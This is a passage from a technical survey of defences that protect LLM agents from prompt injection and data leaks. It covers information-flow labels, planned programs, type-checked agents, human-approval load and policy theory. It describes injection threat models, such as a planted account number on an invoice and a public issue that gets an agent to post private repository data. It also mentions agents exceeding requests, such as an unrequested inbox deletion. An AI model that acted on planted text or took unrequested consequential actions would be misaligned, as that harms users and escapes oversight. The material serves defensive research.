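Averaged over the four suites, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the plain agent's under the same rules with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1. The researchers emphasise this comparison. Compared with an agent that has no rules, utility fell from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 84% to 61% with o1. These losses seem too large to call modest, as the researchers do.

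Variables improve results except on travel tasks. Many of these tasks use tools that may act on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaves, so the rules barely limit the plain agent. With variables, GPT-4o often mixed up their names or forgot to query the isolated model. A better model fixes these mistakes, and o1 made fewer of them. But a better model can't help with the to-do request or the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, because the rules block these on purpose.

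Hiding data can also change what the agent does. One banking task asks it to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. The monitor hid the transactions' subject lines, which outsiders can write, and showed the amounts and dates. The agent judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no rule, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision, but the agent acted without reading the subject lines, which a careful person would have checked first.

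### CaMeL: the request as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others published in 2025, also separates a privileged model from an isolated one. The difference is that the privileged model writes the whole plan before anything has run. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with checks in temporal logic, the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. For the refund request it could be:

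```
payments = list_transactions(days=14)
received = [p for p in payments if p.incoming and in_last_week(p.date)]
refund = received[0]
send_money(recipient=refund.sender, amount=refund.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches capabilities to every value. A capability records the value's sources and permitted readers, so it functions as a label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' capabilities against that tool's rule. Developers write these rules in advance, and the same rules apply to every request.

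The user's request shapes the program, which already restricts the agent much as a policy would. No payment message can add a second transfer, because the program contains only one. The program also takes the recipient and the amount from the same payment, so an attacker can't pair their own account with somebody else's amount, which the Sapien and ToolFence policies allow.

The rule for send_money must still specify which sources are acceptable for a recipient. If it accepts only the user, every refund fails or needs approval. If it accepts the bank's records, the program above works. But if the program had asked the isolated model who should get the refund, a misleading payment message could have changed the answer, and the rule would still have accepted it because its source would still have been the bank's records. Tracking by source can't distinguish between pieces of data that share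 a source label.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4) on the 21 tasks of AgentDojo's Slack suite. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with the rules off and 4 to 6 with them on. Since current models can usually write a workable plan in advance when the rules are off, most of the loss comes from the rules. Two years of better models have not removed it, at least on this suite, where many tasks depend on messages the agent has not yet read.

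*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes multi-CaMeL, other researchers' extension of the design to several cooperating agents. Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so that one agent's data never appears among another agent's instructions.

### Type-checked agent programs

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova propose letting the agent write programs as it goes, in a language whose type checker enforces the policy. Their system, ELBA, uses Haskell, in which a function's type specifies what effects it may have on the outside world. A developer gives the agent a small library and a required type. Before running a program, ELBA checks it against that type, and if it doesn't fit, ELBA rejects it and returns the error so the model can try again. On AgentDojo, ELBA rejected a program in about one in eight runs.

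The simplest example is a rule about where an argument may come from. A literature agent may write only citations that it fetched from the computer science bibliography DBLP. The library's write function accepts only values of type Trusted, which only the fetch function returns. In 100 tasks, ELBA wrote 925 citations with no invented authors, years or identifiers, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

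ELBA enforces flow rules with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label and raises it to cover everything the program reads. The agent can delegate untrusted text to a sub-agent and receive the result sealed, as with a FIDES variable. Unlike the isolated model in FIDES or CaMeL, the sub-agent may call tools, because the labels limit what it can do once it has read something untrusted. The types determine which operations a program may contain, and LIO checks the labels while the program runs.

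With flow rules on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. With the rules off, it completed 14 to 18. The two systems differ in both programming model and rules, so the comparison with CaMeL doesn't show how much each contributes. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL because its agents keep calling the model as they read.

All four models resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks in both systems, even with the rules off, so FIDES's count of 152 successful injections is weak evidence of how easily the planted texts would fool a model from 2026. To test the rules, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova had to simulate a hijacked sub-agent by replacing its instructions with the attacker's text. Without rules, between 425 and 621 of 735 simulated attacks failed, depending on the model. With rules, all 735 failed for every model, after the researchers discounted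 29 runs in which the benchmark counted a harmless page visit as a success. The rules also reduced the share of tasks completed under these attacks from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Leaks through the choice of calls

Under either rule, the monitor checks the labels on data and decisions. An agent can reveal private information without sending any restricted data. Suppose two public health leaflets, one on diabetes and one on asthma, are stored in variables. The agent reads a patient's medical file and then posts one of the leaflets to a public page. Anyone may read either leaflet, so the outgoing rule allows either post, but the public can still infer the patient's condition from which leaflet the agent chose.

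Costa and colleagues state precisely what FIDES guarantees, and the guarantee stops short of this case. Take a fixed sequence of tool calls and treat it as a function g that turns the stored data before the calls into the stored data after them. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on every public entry, though they may differ in the secret ones. FIDES ensures that

```
if  d₁ =_L d₂  then  g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)
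```

This property is called explicit secrecy. It means that if somebody changed "diabetes" to "asthma" in the file, the same sequence of calls would leave the same data in public places. Explicit secrecy does not rule out the leaflet example, because a different file leads to a different sequence of calls, and so to a different g.

Non-interference is the stronger property that covers both cases. It requires the public outcome of the whole run, including the agent's choice of what to do next, to be the same for both files. Costa and colleagues decided against enforcing it because in practice it would forbid nearly every call that writes to a public place after any call that may have read a secret. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, make the same compromise. Their model does not include the timing of calls or the size of network messages.

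The risk of an agent leaking data through its choices depends on how many permitted choices it has. A single choice between two leaflets reveals one bit, which is enough to show whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, but copying out a whole file one bit at a time would take a very long series of calls.

Garby, Gordon and Sands take the stricter route in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a small programming language for agents. They formally prove non-interference for the language and formally verify its interpreter. Their test agent, which uses a subset of CaMeL's rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks, could do certain kinds of task only if the programmers relaxed the defences, and the language requires them to write each exception into the program. They also report holes in CaMeL's defences, which suggests that informal tracking is easy to get wrong even for specialists.

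### Flows that tracking misses

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that label tracking in agents misses three kinds of flow. An agent may paraphrase a source until no original text remains. A source may change which tool the agent calls without any of its content appearing in the call. And an agent may store something in long-term memory and use it days later, in a session where the monitor can no longer trace its source.

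Their alternative, NeuroTaint, analyzes the log of a finished run. For each call that could cause harm, it checks whether the arguments contain the source's content, using planted marker strings, shared text and similarity of meaning. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call if the source had contained something neutral. For the third kind of flow, it saves labels with the agent's memory and restores them in later sessions.

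The researchers built TaintBench to test this. It has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, and in half of them data or influence passes from an untrusted source to the sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

The baseline missed 92 of 200 flows, but these results do not show that FIDES itself would miss as many. The baseline mostly looks for a known path from a source tool to a sensitive tool. It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. As Costa and colleagues describe it, FIDES labels everything the model writes after reading an untrusted page, including paraphrases, and the influence rule covers both the decision to call a tool and the arguments.

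The gap in memory is more serious. In the formal model behind FIDES, data that a tool stores keeps its label, but in practice this works only if every memory tool saves the label and returns it with the data. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and puts it into a report three days later. If the memory tool saved only the text, the report doesn't inherit the forecast's label.

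Many of the 106 false alarms came from harmless runs in which the agent read an untrusted page and then wrote a report that used nothing sensitive from it. Full tracking would raise similar alarms, because conservative labels treat such a report as tainted. NeuroTaint can tell many of these cases apart, but it works after the call has run, and its judgement rests partly on similarity scores and a language model's guess. It is useful for auditing but cannot replace a monitor that has to decide before money or data leaves. Cai and colleagues designed both the tool and the benchmark.

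### Labels as the thing to translate

In the AgentDojo tests of FIDES, the researchers assigned each of 27 tools one of three generic rules, which did not change with the user's task. A request like "nobody but the clinic may see what is in the file" has no effect on such a system until somebody turns it into a label or a stricter rule.

The rule assigned to sending email allows a message if the recipients may read the content or if the decision to send it came from a trusted conversation. The second condition makes sense when a user asks an agent to share a report with somebody new, because the user has authorised it. If the content contains a web link from an untrusted source, the decision must come from a trusted conversation, since the link could carry data out. For the medical request, the same rule lets the agent send the file to anyone, including the wrong clinic by mistake, as long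 as no injection prompted it.

To enforce what the user said, a policy generator would have to write something like this:

```
readers(medical_file.pdf) = {patient, clinic}
clinic = site northside.example        # from the user's contacts
outgoing rule: no exception for trusted conversations
```

This policy is shorter than any of the earlier ones for the request, and it does not specify how many searches the agent needs or in what order it works. Writing it takes a different kind of understanding, because the generator has to recognise a restriction on data in the user's sentence and connect "the clinic" with an address. Costa and colleagues leave labels and rules that adapt to the user's request to future work, and warn that relying on language models' decisions there could weaken the guarantees.

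Most users won't state any restriction, so most labels have to come from the data's source. For each tool on a new server, Microsoft says a developer must describe the result's structure, write a function that passes labels from the arguments to the result, and either write a rule in Rego or choose a built-in one. Its example rule for posting to a chat channel fetches the channel's current members and checks whether each of them may read the message. If some may not, the post still goes ahead when the conversation is trusted. When it isn't trusted, the user sees who would gain access and has to approve the post.

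Where nobody writes this code, software can use cautious defaults, such as treating every result from the open web as untrusted and every result behind a login as private. Microsoft and GitHub have added coarse labels to GitHub's tools for agents, which mark files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted. This stops a known attack in which a stranger opens an issue on a public project asking for information from a private one, and the agent posts that information publicly. But a private repository can contain text that a colleague pasted from a customer's email, and an injection in that text would be labeled trusted.

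Reader sets have a similar weakness. FIDES infers an email's readers from its sender and recipients, so the label is too strict if one of them has since forwarded the email. A label based on a shared folder's outdated member list can be too loose, and the outgoing rule then lets the agent send the data to someone who should no longer see it.

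## When labels block legitimate work, and how exceptions are granted

Labels only become stricter as an agent works, so the monitor may block calls that the user wants. This is called label creep, and it happens within two reads in the to-do request. Suppose the user shares the list with a colleague, Bob, who can edit it. The list has two tasks: email Alice a summary of notes.md, and forward Acme's invoice to the accounts department.

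| Proposed call | Conversation's label before the call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| read_file("todo.txt") | anyone, trusted | allowed |
| read_file("notes.md") | user and Bob, untrusted | allowed, since nothing leaves |
| send_email to Alice | user only, untrusted | denied |
| forward_email to accounts | user only, untrusted | denied |

Reading the list makes the conversation untrusted, because Bob could have planted something in the list. From then on, the influence rule bars every payment, deletion or other consequential call, even one the user wrote on the list. The email rule in Costa and colleagues' tests is looser because it also allows an email if its recipients are allowed to read everything that went into it. But Alice isn't allowed to read the list and Bob isn't allowed to read notes.md, so only the user can read text that draws on both, and this rule blocks the email to Alice too.

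Hiding the list in a FIDES variable doesn't help, because the agent has to know the tasks to do them. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that no further read can clear a refusal caused by a label, since each read either leaves the label unchanged or tightens it. The agent therefore stays blocked unless something other than a read makes an exception.

### Stored data and later requests

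A new conversation starts with a fresh label, but many agents keep data between requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the agent pays the attacker on Tuesday, even if it ignores every planted instruction.

SPA, their system, stores each result with its label. For a new request, the planning model sees a description of each stored result, including its format and purpose, but not its contents. Like CaMeL, SPA has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. It then traces the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a rule. A step inside an "if" takes on the label of the data that the condition tests. SPA would therefore reject a plan that posts one of two public leaflets depending on a patient's diagnosis,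 although FIDES would allow the post.

A rejected plan ends the request. SPA does not tell the planning model what was wrong, so that planted content cannot influence the next plan through refusals.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version that spreads each task over two to five requests. On AgentDojo, the label checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero and utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. On AgentDojo-MQ, the checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2% and utility from 62.5% to 35.3%. About half of the AgentDojo runs with label checks stopped because the plan broke a flow rule, typically by passing a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input.

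Planning before reading therefore provided nearly all of the measured protection, while the label checks reduced utility by 24 percentage points and stopped four of the 949 attacks. But these attacks barely test the invoice example, since only 0.6% of them succeeded even when the planning model could see the stored contents. Label checks should matter more against a false account number, which can pass through a sensible plan.

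The planning model could usually find stored data from the descriptions. When an earlier request had stored a result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. The difficulty is what the agent may do with the data afterwards. Girrens and Wang suggest separate labels for each field, separate requirements for each argument, or a limited endorsement after an explicit check.

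### Who relaxes a label

An endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, which would let the agent act on the to-do list. A declassification allows more parties to read the data, which would let Alice receive a summary influenced by a list she may not read. Both give up part of the guarantee, so it matters who grants them and what that person can see when deciding.

The user's request can settle some cases before the agent starts. Costa and colleagues' email rule lets the agent send a report to someone new if the conversation is trusted, which in effect declassifies the report for that person. A request could also endorse data. Sapien's deferred sub-policies treat the to-do list as part of the request, and a policy generator could similarly write an endorsement of todo.txt. The user would then be vouching for the list without having seen what Bob added.

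A person who decides on an exception during the task can inspect the data first, but may approve it without reading carefully. A rule that a developer writes in advance applies the same test every time, whether or not an exception makes sense in that situation.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system built on FIDES that leaves decisions about exceptions to a person but tries to ask less often. FIDES doesn't show the agent's model the flow rules it enforces, so the model may reveal a variable needlessly and have its next call blocked. Prudentia states each tool's rule in the tool's description and shows the model the label of its own conversation. Before revealing a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, justify the step and list the calls it plans to make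 afterwards.

The agent can then ask the user to endorse the variable's contents before revealing them, and if the user does, the conversation stays trusted. Or it can reveal them without asking, which makes the conversation untrusted, so a person must approve each later call that breaks a rule. If a harmless email contains ten tasks that each require a consequential call, the first option takes one question and the second takes ten approvals.

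The agent doesn't need to ask if no consequential call follows. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent planned only to show these to the user, so it revealed the text without asking and finished without any interventions. The model chooses between the two strategies, but it cannot skip a required approval, because the monitor uses the labels to determine when to involve a person.

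The single question is also riskier. If an attacker has added an eleventh task to the email and the user endorses the email without noticing, the monitor will allow that task too. Approving each call separately would have shown the user the unexpected one just before it ran. But people who receive many such questions tend to stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work.

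The design deliberately leaves out declassification. Whether private data may go to a new reader depends on the situation, and a person can judge that better for a particular call. For the medical request, the user might approve one search that mentions diabetes, but declassifying the whole file would let every later search include any detail from it.

### Counting human interventions

Kolluri and colleagues use two measures that both count the calls a person would have to approve. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in run τ that the flow rules do not permit, and n the number of tasks. HITL stands for "human in the loop", and TCR for "task completion rate".

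```
HITL load = sum of v(τ) over the runs that completed their task

TCR@k     = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n
```

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

They use these measures to argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defences. Researchers compared the defended agent's TCR@0, where a blocked call could fail the task, with an undefended agent's TCR@∞, as though someone had approved each of its calls. Products often require such approvals. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user about the rest. A fairer baseline is therefore an agent without labels that needs approval for every consequential call.

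The table compares this baseline with FIDES and Prudentia on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The figures are means over five runs.

| Model | TCR@0: approve every consequential call | TCR@0: FIDES | TCR@0: Prudentia | HITL load: approve every consequential call | HITL load: FIDES | HITL load: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
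| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

FIDES completed 20 to 26 percentage points more tasks without intervention than the baseline, so by this measure labels let the agent do more by itself. This is a gain for users who would otherwise approve every consequential call. Users who would have let the agent run freely still lose utility with FIDES, in exchange for protection.

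Kolluri and colleagues' headline results for Prudentia are a gain of up to nine points over FIDES with no interventions, using o3-mini, and up to 1.9 times fewer interventions, using o4-mini. With GPT-5, the gain was almost 16 points and there were 5.7 times fewer interventions. With GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures. The design seems to depend on a model that can plan around the rules.

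Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can have a lower load because it fails more tasks. FIDES with GPT-4o has a load of 7.8, but even with unlimited approvals it completed only 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for the baseline. No one approved calls in these tests because the researchers assumed that a person would accept every call in a successful run. Prudentia also cost about two to two and a half times as much per task as FIDES with GPT-4o, though the researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

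On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no interventions, while the baseline needed between one and four approvals per task on average. But the user tasks consist of posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to read what strangers have written. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to do about as well on WASP. The result is weak evidence about requests like the to-do list, where the text the agent reads determines what it has to do.

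### Ways around a refusal

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, gives the agent more ways to continue after a refusal. Before a call runs, its monitor checks the label that the conversation would have afterward. Checking the label from before the call would let a tool read a confidential ledger and email it in a single call. When the monitor blocks a call, it reports the ways to continue that the developer's rules allow.

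One way to allow a blocked call is to grant an exception for that call alone. The exception can come from a person, a fixed rule or a second model, within limits the developer sets. It doesn't change the conversation's label or cover later calls, so ten tasks from an untrusted list could need ten exceptions. Another way is to use a sanitiser, a trusted program that removes sensitive details before the data moves on.

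The agent can also read restricted data in a child branch, a temporary copy of its conversation. The branch starts with the parent's label, and anything it reads tightens only its own label. The branch can then return values in a format that the parent fixed in advance. In one of the researchers' test scenarios, an agent has to confirm that an employee's HR record is on file, log a ticket and send a routine update to the whole company. If the agent reads the record in its main conversation, it can no longer send the company-wide email. A branch could instead read the record and return only "yes".

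For the to-do list, the format could be:

```
task:    email_summary or forward_invoice
file:    one of the user's file names
contact: one of the user's contacts
```

The agent can then act without seeing any free text. As with the restricted answers in FIDES, Bob can't insert an instruction, but he can still choose a permitted contact who shouldn't receive the summary. A developer has to declare in advance that the agent may trust the values, because the format doesn't make them trustworthy. This declaration is an endorsement by fixed rule. The developer must make a similar declaration to let more people read the values.

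Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models from 2026 on AgentThreatBench, a benchmark of agent security threats, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 corporate scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Utility was 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp. Removing the suggested routes from the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its utility on Bench-Corp to 35.0%, and removing child branches instead lowered it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, so security depended on the blocking rather than on the routes, which accounted for most of the utility.

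The researchers did not use AgentDojo, partly because most of its tasks end soon after the agent reads something and acts on it, so they can't measure how much a label gets in the way of later work. But Bench-Corp has the opposite bias, since the researchers designed its scenarios around APPA's mechanisms. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. Their rules did not cover several things the scenarios test, such as exact recipients and the order of steps.

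### An isolated checker for doubtful content

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that bases declassification on the destination. It protects private records against outsiders who talk an agent into disclosing them, for example by asking it to fill in its part of a shared document. Its monitor allows anything to go to trusted recipients and nothing to blocked ones. If the agent has read protected records and tries to write to an unknown recipient, the monitor sends the records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which sees none of the conversation and reports only whether the text is safe.

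The agent can also ask the owner of the records for consent, which makes the recipient trusted for those records.

If a monitor applied this design to web searches in the medical request, the checker could allow a search for clinic opening hours after the agent had opened the file. Labels alone would block that search. The checker could still block a search for "type 2 diabetes intake form", even if the file contained only the code E11. But it can miss a paraphrase, and FlowSeal's formal guarantee does not cover the checker's mistakes.

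On the shared-document attack, 52.2% of the sensitive items leaked when the agent relied on a detailed privacy prompt, and 0.5% leaked with FlowSeal. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests. The labels identify which messages need checking, and a checker then judges the doubtful content. The agent needs that judgement to stay usable, because utility fell to zero when the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked all doubtful content. When they replaced it with a rule that allowed all of it, 24.9% of the items leaked.

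The harmless requests asked for general advice and didn't require protected records. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate need for the records and the owner consented when asked. With FlowSeal, the agent disclosed them in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% under the defences based on language models alone. Shim and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent asking for consent less often. They also leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so FlowSeal has no counterpart to the influence rule.

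### The agent's own mistakes

Flow rules also permit an agent's own mistakes, such as the unrequested inbox deletion in the first section, and no exception can fix this. If a trusted to-do list includes cancelling Thursday's dentist appointment and the agent cancels Tuesday's, the monitor allows it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that flow control can replace human approval only for security, because it does not catch a model's misreadings or inventions. Under Prudentia, GPT-5's HITL load fell from 52 to about seven, so in most cases nobody would have seen the consequential call before it ran.

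APPA includes action rules, which can cover some of this gap. Its monitor records which actions have succeeded, and a rule can require one action before another or forbid repeating one. In one Bench-Corp scenario, the user asks the agent to email a release announcement to one address and then to an archive, but the policy allows it to be sent only once. Labels cannot enforce that limit because the first email doesn't change how confidential the information is.

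*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks and provides the clearest measurements of what each contributes. The path check records where values came from and looks for a route from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. The authority check compares a tool call's effects with permissions compiled from the user's request, which limit the call's purpose, resources, arguments and budget. Text written by the agent's model cannot widen these permissions.

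Li and colleagues tested the checks separately, using the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27B. These are the results for two of their benchmarks, AgentDojo and PASB:

| Checks | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, utility | PASB, attack success | PASB, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 100.0% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
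| Both | 0.0% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The path check alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks but also blocked most of the legitimate work, which is a form of label creep. The authority check alone stopped the attacks on both benchmarks while blocking much less legitimate work. Adding the path check to it gave no measurable security gain in these tests, and Li and colleagues report no unique security benefit from the full combination.

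Labels are still useful. An authority check works best when the attacker wants something the user didn't ask for, as in many benchmark attacks. It is weaker against a leak through a call the user did ask for, such as the web search in the medical request. PACE's authority check also includes a confidentiality condition, so the experiment does not fully separate the two ideas.

In the version Li and colleagues tested, the authority check can restore a call that the path check blocked, so the user's request in effect grants the exception. This recovers much of the lost utility but gives up the formal guarantee that no recorded path leads from untrusted data to the unsafe effect. The proofs cover a stricter version, for which Li and colleagues report no results.

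Across three models and eight benchmarks, the tested version had the lowest or tied-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. Its utility was at most three points below the undefended agent's. But on the smaller sample used to separate the components' effects, utility on the AgentDyn benchmark fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

Comparisons between these systems also depend heavily on the test set-up. Li and colleagues report that FIDES let through 24% to 40% of WASP attacks, whereas Kolluri and colleagues, who work with FIDES's own code, expect it to let none through, matching Prudentia. Li and colleagues also report that AgentDojo's most effective group of attacks always succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna without a defence, but Kravchenko and colleagues saw the same model resist every AgentDojo attack in 160 office-workspace runs.

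## Which user requests each kind of policy can express

Unlike benchmark scores, the rules that a policy language can express do not depend on the model, the attacks or the test set-up. Even a perfect generator cannot write a policy that its language cannot express. Computer scientists worked out the main limits long before language-model agents existed, by studying what a monitor must observe to detect a violation.

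### One call or a whole run

An allowlist rule checks each call against fixed conditions, so if it permits a call, it permits that call at any point in the task and any number of times. An allowlist therefore cannot forbid repeating a call or making the same calls in a different order. In the refund request, for example, paying the right person twice is wrong even though each payment looks correct. Cedar and Rego have the same limit unless the monitor adds facts about earlier calls to the authorization request.

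A stateful policy checks each call against everything that has happened so far in the run. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) how much a monitor can enforce with this information. His monitors watch a system's steps and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. They don't know what the system will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. He proved that they can enforce only policies that meet these conditions:

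- The policy gives a verdict on each run by itself.
- A run that has broken the policy stays in breach, whatever happens next.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind, called safety properties, require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. An automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", can enforce this rule by rejecting any message in the second state. The Sapien policy for the medical request has nearly the same structure, since after opening the file the agent may only submit the form to the clinic. Basin (2012) also places access control based on past actions in this class. Schneider's monitors end the run, whereas an agent's monitor usually refuses a call and lets the agent continue. Schneider considers a monitor that substitutes an acceptable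 step to be essentially the same as one that ends the run.

When two monitors of this type check the same run, they enforce both policies, so an organisation can add a label rule to a Sapien policy without weakening either. This doesn't hold for the tested version of PACE, in which one check can overrule the other.

A monitor can block an agent's actions, but it cannot make the agent do the task. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts safety properties with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Refund the person who sent me money last week" requires a payment, but a monitor can only stop the agent from making a wrong payment. A policy can therefore express at most the restrictions that a request implies.

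### Confidentiality compares runs

On the strictest reading, "nobody but the clinic may see what is in the file" means that outsiders should learn nothing about the file from anything the agent does. Suppose the agent searches for "clinics with wheelchair access". Whether this reveals something about the patient depends on whether the agent would have made the same search with a different file, which cannot be determined from a log of one run.

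Clarkson and Schneider therefore define such policies over S, the set of all runs that a system can produce. In simplified form:

```
rule about single runs:   every r in S obeys the rule

non-interference:         for every r in S there is an r′ in S such that
                            r′ has no secret inputs, and
                            outsiders see the same events in r and r′
```

A hyperproperty is a policy on the whole set of runs. For the medical request, non-interference means that every search and page visit that outsiders can observe could also have happened without the file. A limit on the average response time over all runs has nothing to do with secrecy, but it is also a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

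Removing some of a program's possible runs never breaks a rule about single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty, which is a rule about the whole set of possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The program satisfies the policy that its possible outputs must not depend on secrets, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options makes the program always output the secret, which violates the policy.

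An agent's policy could leak information in the same way. Suppose a Progent policy lets the agent post either of two public leaflets, one on diabetes and one on asthma. A model that has read the medical file then narrows the policy to the diabetes leaflet. Progent's solver accepts the change, and the post reveals the diagnosis.

A monitor that sees one run cannot enforce non-interference exactly. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce some other policy that implies non-interference. Such a policy may forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. The Sapien policy for the medical request is a milder example. Outsiders see only the searches and page visits that the agent made before it opened the file, so these cannot depend on the file's contents. However, the agent cannot search after opening the file.

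Costa and colleagues describe what monitoring with labels can enforce as a combination of explicit secrecy and safety properties. Explicit secrecy allows the leak through the choice of leaflet, so FIDES's labels miss it. The labels also block a harmless repeat of an earlier search.

Labels are a kind of stateful policy, because a conversation's label summarises what the agent has read so far. With labels, unlike with a Sapien policy, the author doesn't have to decide in advance which calls the agent may make after reading the file.

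A system could come closer to strict confidentiality by comparing several runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics for writing policies that compare runs and algorithms for checking them, including by monitoring. For an agent, the obvious comparison is a second run with an empty file, which roughly doubles the computation. The language model may also choose different searches in the two runs for reasons unrelated to the file. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

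### The five parts of a flow

In the medical request, the user wants the clinic to have the information, so the goal isn't complete secrecy. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is designed for such cases. According to *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), the theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where social norms determine what is appropriate. It describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition of transfer (the "transmission principle"). All five are needed to judge a flow conclusively.

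The table divides the medical request into these parts and shows where each target language can hold them.

| Part | Medical request | Allowlist with arguments | Cedar or Rego | Sapien | FIDES labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | Only through the file's path | A stored fact about the file | Only through the file's path | Not recorded |
| Sender | The agent, for the patient | Assumed | The caller's identity | Assumed | Assumed |
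| Recipient | The clinic | A condition on the destination | A condition on the destination | A condition on the destination | The set of permitted readers |
| Type of information | What the file says | The file's path, but not text derived from the file | A label, if the monitor supplies one | The stored text, but not paraphrases | A label that passes to derived data |
| Condition of transfer | To fill in the intake form | Only through the choice of tools | Any fact that the monitor supplies | The order and number of calls | Not recorded |

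Labels are best at expressing the type of data and its recipient, but they don't express the purpose. With the label {patient, clinic}, the outgoing rule also lets the agent send the file to the clinic next month in reply to a customer survey. Sapien's policy ends after the form is submitted, so it can limit the transfer to that form. Cedar and Rego can express all five parts, but only because they accept whatever facts the monitor provides.

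Even a system designed around the five parts may not use all of them in its decisions. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that decides which clinic documents a language model may retrieve for a staff member. Each document's label has fields for the subject, recipients, type and condition, while the sender is always the document store. The gate checks the permitted roles and the sensitivity level, and for sensitive records it also requires that the staff member be assigned to that patient. The condition field only records which principle the other checks are meant to implement. Because each label covers a whole document, the gate cannot release a billing code without the diagnosis next to it.

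Thornton and colleagues distinguish fields that describe a document from fields that specify who should receive it. A document's text is good evidence of its sensitivity but often doesn't determine who may read it. In their tests, language models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of 105 invented clinic documents but reproduced the list of permitted roles for as few as 23%. The phrase "nobody but the clinic" is valuable because it specifies who may read the file.

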